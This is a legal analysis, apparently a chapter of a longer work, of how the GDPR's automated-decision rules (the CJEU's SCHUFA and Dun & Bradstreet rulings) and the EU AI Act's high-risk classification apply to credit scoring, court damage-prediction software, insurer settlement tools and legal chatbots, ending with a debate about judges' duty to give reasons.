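A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. The woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the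 actual decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the German judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article applies when:

- there is a decision;
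- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone);
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also saw a gap in legal protection if only the lender was treated as having made a decision. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her a full one because it did not know how the score worked.

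Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The lender is still responsible for refusing the loan, but the agency can no longer avoid these duties by saying that the lender makes the decision.

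### How strong is "strongly"?

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The CJEU set no percentage for reliance, so the next dispute may be about how to measure it.

Counting how often a user follows a number exactly would be a poor test. Suppose an insurer adds €500 to every predicted award before making an offer. The offers never match the predictions, but if the software had predicted €10,000 more for the same claim, the offer would have been €10,000 higher. A better measure is

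reliance = change in the offer / change in the prediction

This value is 1 for that insurer and 0 for an insurer that ignores the software. The comparison must use the same claim with different predictions, because a serious injury raises both figures even if nobody looks at the software. A claimant cannot run this test, but a regulator could require the insurer to run it.

### What explanation a person can demand

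In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient in an automated assessment. According to CJEU papers, the contract would have cost €10 a month.

She asked how the assessment worked. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but does not have to disclose the algorithm. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it to find a mistake. It may be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed without one late payment.

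Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that national law may not impose such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in private. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges who upheld Loomis's sentence never examined the secret formula behind his score.

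### Which court software is high-risk

The GDPR protects people when others process their data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category, but they are not binding and the Commission may change them. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if it never recommends a result, and a judge's review of the output does not take the system out of the category. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the duties by describing its product as advisory.

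| What the tool does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or the reasons for it | High-risk |
| Selects precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by area of law | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit a claim |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address | Exempt |
| Searches the evidence and builds a timeline | Outside the category |
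| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare court documents | Outside the category |

An exempt system does one of the listed kinds of work but is unlikely to materially influence the decision. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Preparation includes indexing files and pointing a judge to general legal provisions, but not evaluating the case or recommending a result. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

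The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must still register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to supply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The public can therefore find out that a company considers its court software harmless, but may not have enough information to check that assessment.

The line between organising evidence and evaluating it is also less clear than the draft suggests. In the Shenzhen example, a summary left out a dismissed worker's messages about weekend work. A timeline could leave them out just as easily, but it would fall outside the category. The exempt tool that looks for unaddressed facts might have found the messages if it searched the original file.

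The deviation alerts in Jiangsu would probably be high-risk in Europe because the platform predicts a sentence. The draft would exempt a system that compares a completed decision with earlier ones and reports the difference for proper human review, but only if the system does not propose a new assessment.

A prosecutor's tool is harder to classify, because the draft generally treats prosecutors as law enforcement. The high-risk uses in that area include assessing the risk of reoffending and judging the reliability of evidence, but not predicting what sentence a court will impose. Shanghai's 206 system uses a suspect's employment history, so a European version might count as profiling, which is also on the high-risk list. A simpler tool that used only the charge and the amount stolen might fall outside both categories, although a prosecutor could use it to pressure a defendant into a plea.

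### The duties and when they begin

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's accuracy and design it to record events automatically. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act specifically requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias.

The court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

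Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The new date for AI systems used in courts is 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

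Systems in use before the new date generally need not comply unless their design changes significantly. The 2024 text gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. If that deadline still holds, a court that starts using a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without having to meet these duties.

It is less certain when the right to an explanation began to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter were postponed. The right is in a later chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part. A court could therefore refuse a request made today on the ground that no system is legally high-risk yet.

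### A court tool suggests damages

Suppose the cyclist sues in 2028, and new software at the court reads her file and suggests €40,000. The software is high-risk, and because it recommends a specific sum, the exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply.

The company must give the court a tested system that keeps logs automatically, with instructions that state its accuracy. The court must tell the cyclist that it used the software, ensure competent oversight, and explain what role the €40,000 figure played. The judge must decide her case individually and give reasons. The AI Act does not entitle her to the log, and the six-month minimum for keeping it may be too short. If the software suggests the figure in January and the judge rules in September, the court may already have deleted the record she needs for an appeal. National procedural rules could solve this by making the log part of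 the case file.

Article 22 of the GDPR would not normally apply, because a decision is not solely automated when a judge really decides the award. If judges adopted the suggested sum almost every time, she could cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the suggestion was itself the decision. If she succeeded, the court would need a law that authorised the tool and contained safeguards. But in SCHUFA's case one organisation made the score and another used it, and it is unclear how the ruling applies to a court that runs its own software. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so she would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

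Her protection would be weaker in mediation. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that helps an outside mediator is high-risk only if the procedure has legal effects on the parties, and a voluntary agreement generally does not count as such an effect. The same software could then suggest the same €40,000 without being subject to the duties for high-risk systems. In consumer disputes, recent amendments to a separate directive require dispute resolution bodies to tell the parties about automated decision-making and let them request human review of the outcome, but these amendments would not cover an ordinary claim against the driver's insurer.

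### An insurer bases offers on predicted awards

The AI Act does not treat an insurer's settlement software as high-risk. An insurer that is party to a dispute does not act on behalf of a court, and the act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The draft guidelines exclude claims management even in health insurance, though they acknowledge that claims management tools may determine how much a person receives.

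The cyclist therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR. Suppose a forecasting company receives her medical file and returns a figure of €40,000, and the insurer's offers closely follow such figures. She can argue that the company has made an automated decision about her. Article 22 is not limited to predictions of a person's own behaviour, so it should not matter that the software predicts what a court would do.

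If she is right, the company must give her an explanation and have a legal basis for the prediction. The decision would use health data, so it would require her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A contract with the insurer would not be enough. The insurer could add a consent box to its claim form, but if she had to tick it to receive any offer, it would be doubtful whether she had consented freely.

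The insurer could reasonably reply that OQ did not get her loan, whereas the cyclist can reject the offer and sue. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether a low offer affects someone significantly enough. This offer probably does, because a trial would cost the cyclist €10,000 and, unlike a borrower, who can try another bank, she cannot take her claim to another insurer.

Responsibility also depends on how the companies arrange the work. If the insurer runs the software on its own computers and the developer never receives her data, any explanation she is owed must come from the insurer. If an employee also values each claim independently, Article 22 does not apply. She can still ask the insurer for a copy of her personal data, which probably includes the predicted award. That may be her most useful right, because she could then see whether the offer repeated the prediction.

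Even a good explanation might not expose the error. The software predicted €40,000 because it had learned from patients who received only two thirds of the value of their injuries. The kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case would tell the cyclist how the figure would change if her scar were larger or her income higher, but nothing about those earlier awards. She would also need to know which judgments the software had used and whether anyone had corrected the reduced sums.

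### A worker drops her claim after asking a chatbot

A dismissed worker describes her case to a general chatbot, reads that she has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and decides not to sue. The chatbot is not high-risk under the judicial category, because it helps a party rather than a court. Since August 2026, its provider has had to ensure users know they are dealing with AI. Piñeiro (2026) explains this duty in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. The notice does not protect the worker, because she already knew she was using AI.

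The SCHUFA ruling does little to help her either, because no bank, insurer or judge relied on the estimate and she made the decision herself. She can request the personal data that the provider holds about her, including the conversation, but Article 22 probably gives her no right to an explanation of the 20 per cent estimate.

She is also unlikely to get compensation from the provider. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not lost wages. She might have a claim under national contract or consumer law if the provider had advertised reliable legal advice. Otherwise, the provider owes her little beyond the notice. Her employer still owes her any unpaid wages, but she has to claim them before the time limit expires.

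A lawyer who repeated the same 20 per cent figure to her would have owed her competent advice. The lawyer's software would still have been outside the high-risk category, as Cuatrecasas notes in a separate summary of the draft guidelines. It is sensible to treat courts more strictly because a judgment binds people who never chose the software, but people who drop valid claims also lose money. Without imposing all the duties that apply to courts, lawmakers could require any product that gives a numerical chance of winning to state how accurate its predictions were on descriptions written before judgment.

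### Reasons that a losing party can contest

Both EU laws concern how people make and use an output. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that the nature of judging sets a further limit. Legal Theory Blog reproduces the abstract of his article in *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026).

De Oliveira treats the duty of courts to give reasons as part of what makes a judgment binding. In this view, a court can bind the losing party only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification for that particular case that others can review. A prediction is based on a pattern across earlier cases, and however accurate it is on average, the pattern does not explain why this person should receive this result. Courts may therefore use software to support a decision, but the judge's own reasoning must remain the legal act. De Oliveira calls this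 test the "Motivated Adjudication Continuity Standard".

Under this test, a judge could not award the cyclist €40,000 merely because the software predicted it. The judge could cite three earlier judgments about similar injuries, since the cyclist's lawyer could read them and argue that her pain was worse. Shenzhen's drafting tool would be borderline, because the judge chooses the result but a model writes the first draft of the reasons. China's rule that outputs are for reference only would not resolve this, since it concerns who decides the case rather than who writes the reasons.

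The best objection is that the reasons a human judge gives may not reveal what produced the decision. In Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's 2016 experiment, which Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy swayed the federal judges, but they never mentioned it in their written reasons. A judge could similarly adopt the software's figure of €40,000 and then write a careful, personal account of the cyclist's pain and scars. The judgment would appear to satisfy De Oliveira's standard, although the software had determined the sum.

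De Oliveira could answer that reasons exist so that people can contest a judgment, whatever went on in the judge's mind. If the reasons are bad, an appeal court can reject them. This is a good answer when the dispute is about whether the driver caused the accident, but it is much weaker when the dispute is about an amount, because the same description of pain and scars could support either €40,000 or €60,000. The law leaves such choices to the judge, and a predicted figure can influence them most easily.

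Software can be easier to examine than a judge in some respects. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that AI could improve equal treatment and make the trade-offs in judicial decisions more visible, though it might also threaten judges' independence. A researcher can change the claimant's sex and run a model again, but cannot ask a judge to decide the same case again with no memory of it. This is a reason to test models, but the cyclist still would not learn from a test result why she should receive €40,000.

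The duty to give reasons would be a stronger limit if it also covered the software's output. The judgment would have to state that the software suggested €40,000, identify the cases behind that figure, and explain why the judge accepted or rejected it. The cyclist's lawyer could then argue on appeal that those cases were the wrong comparison.
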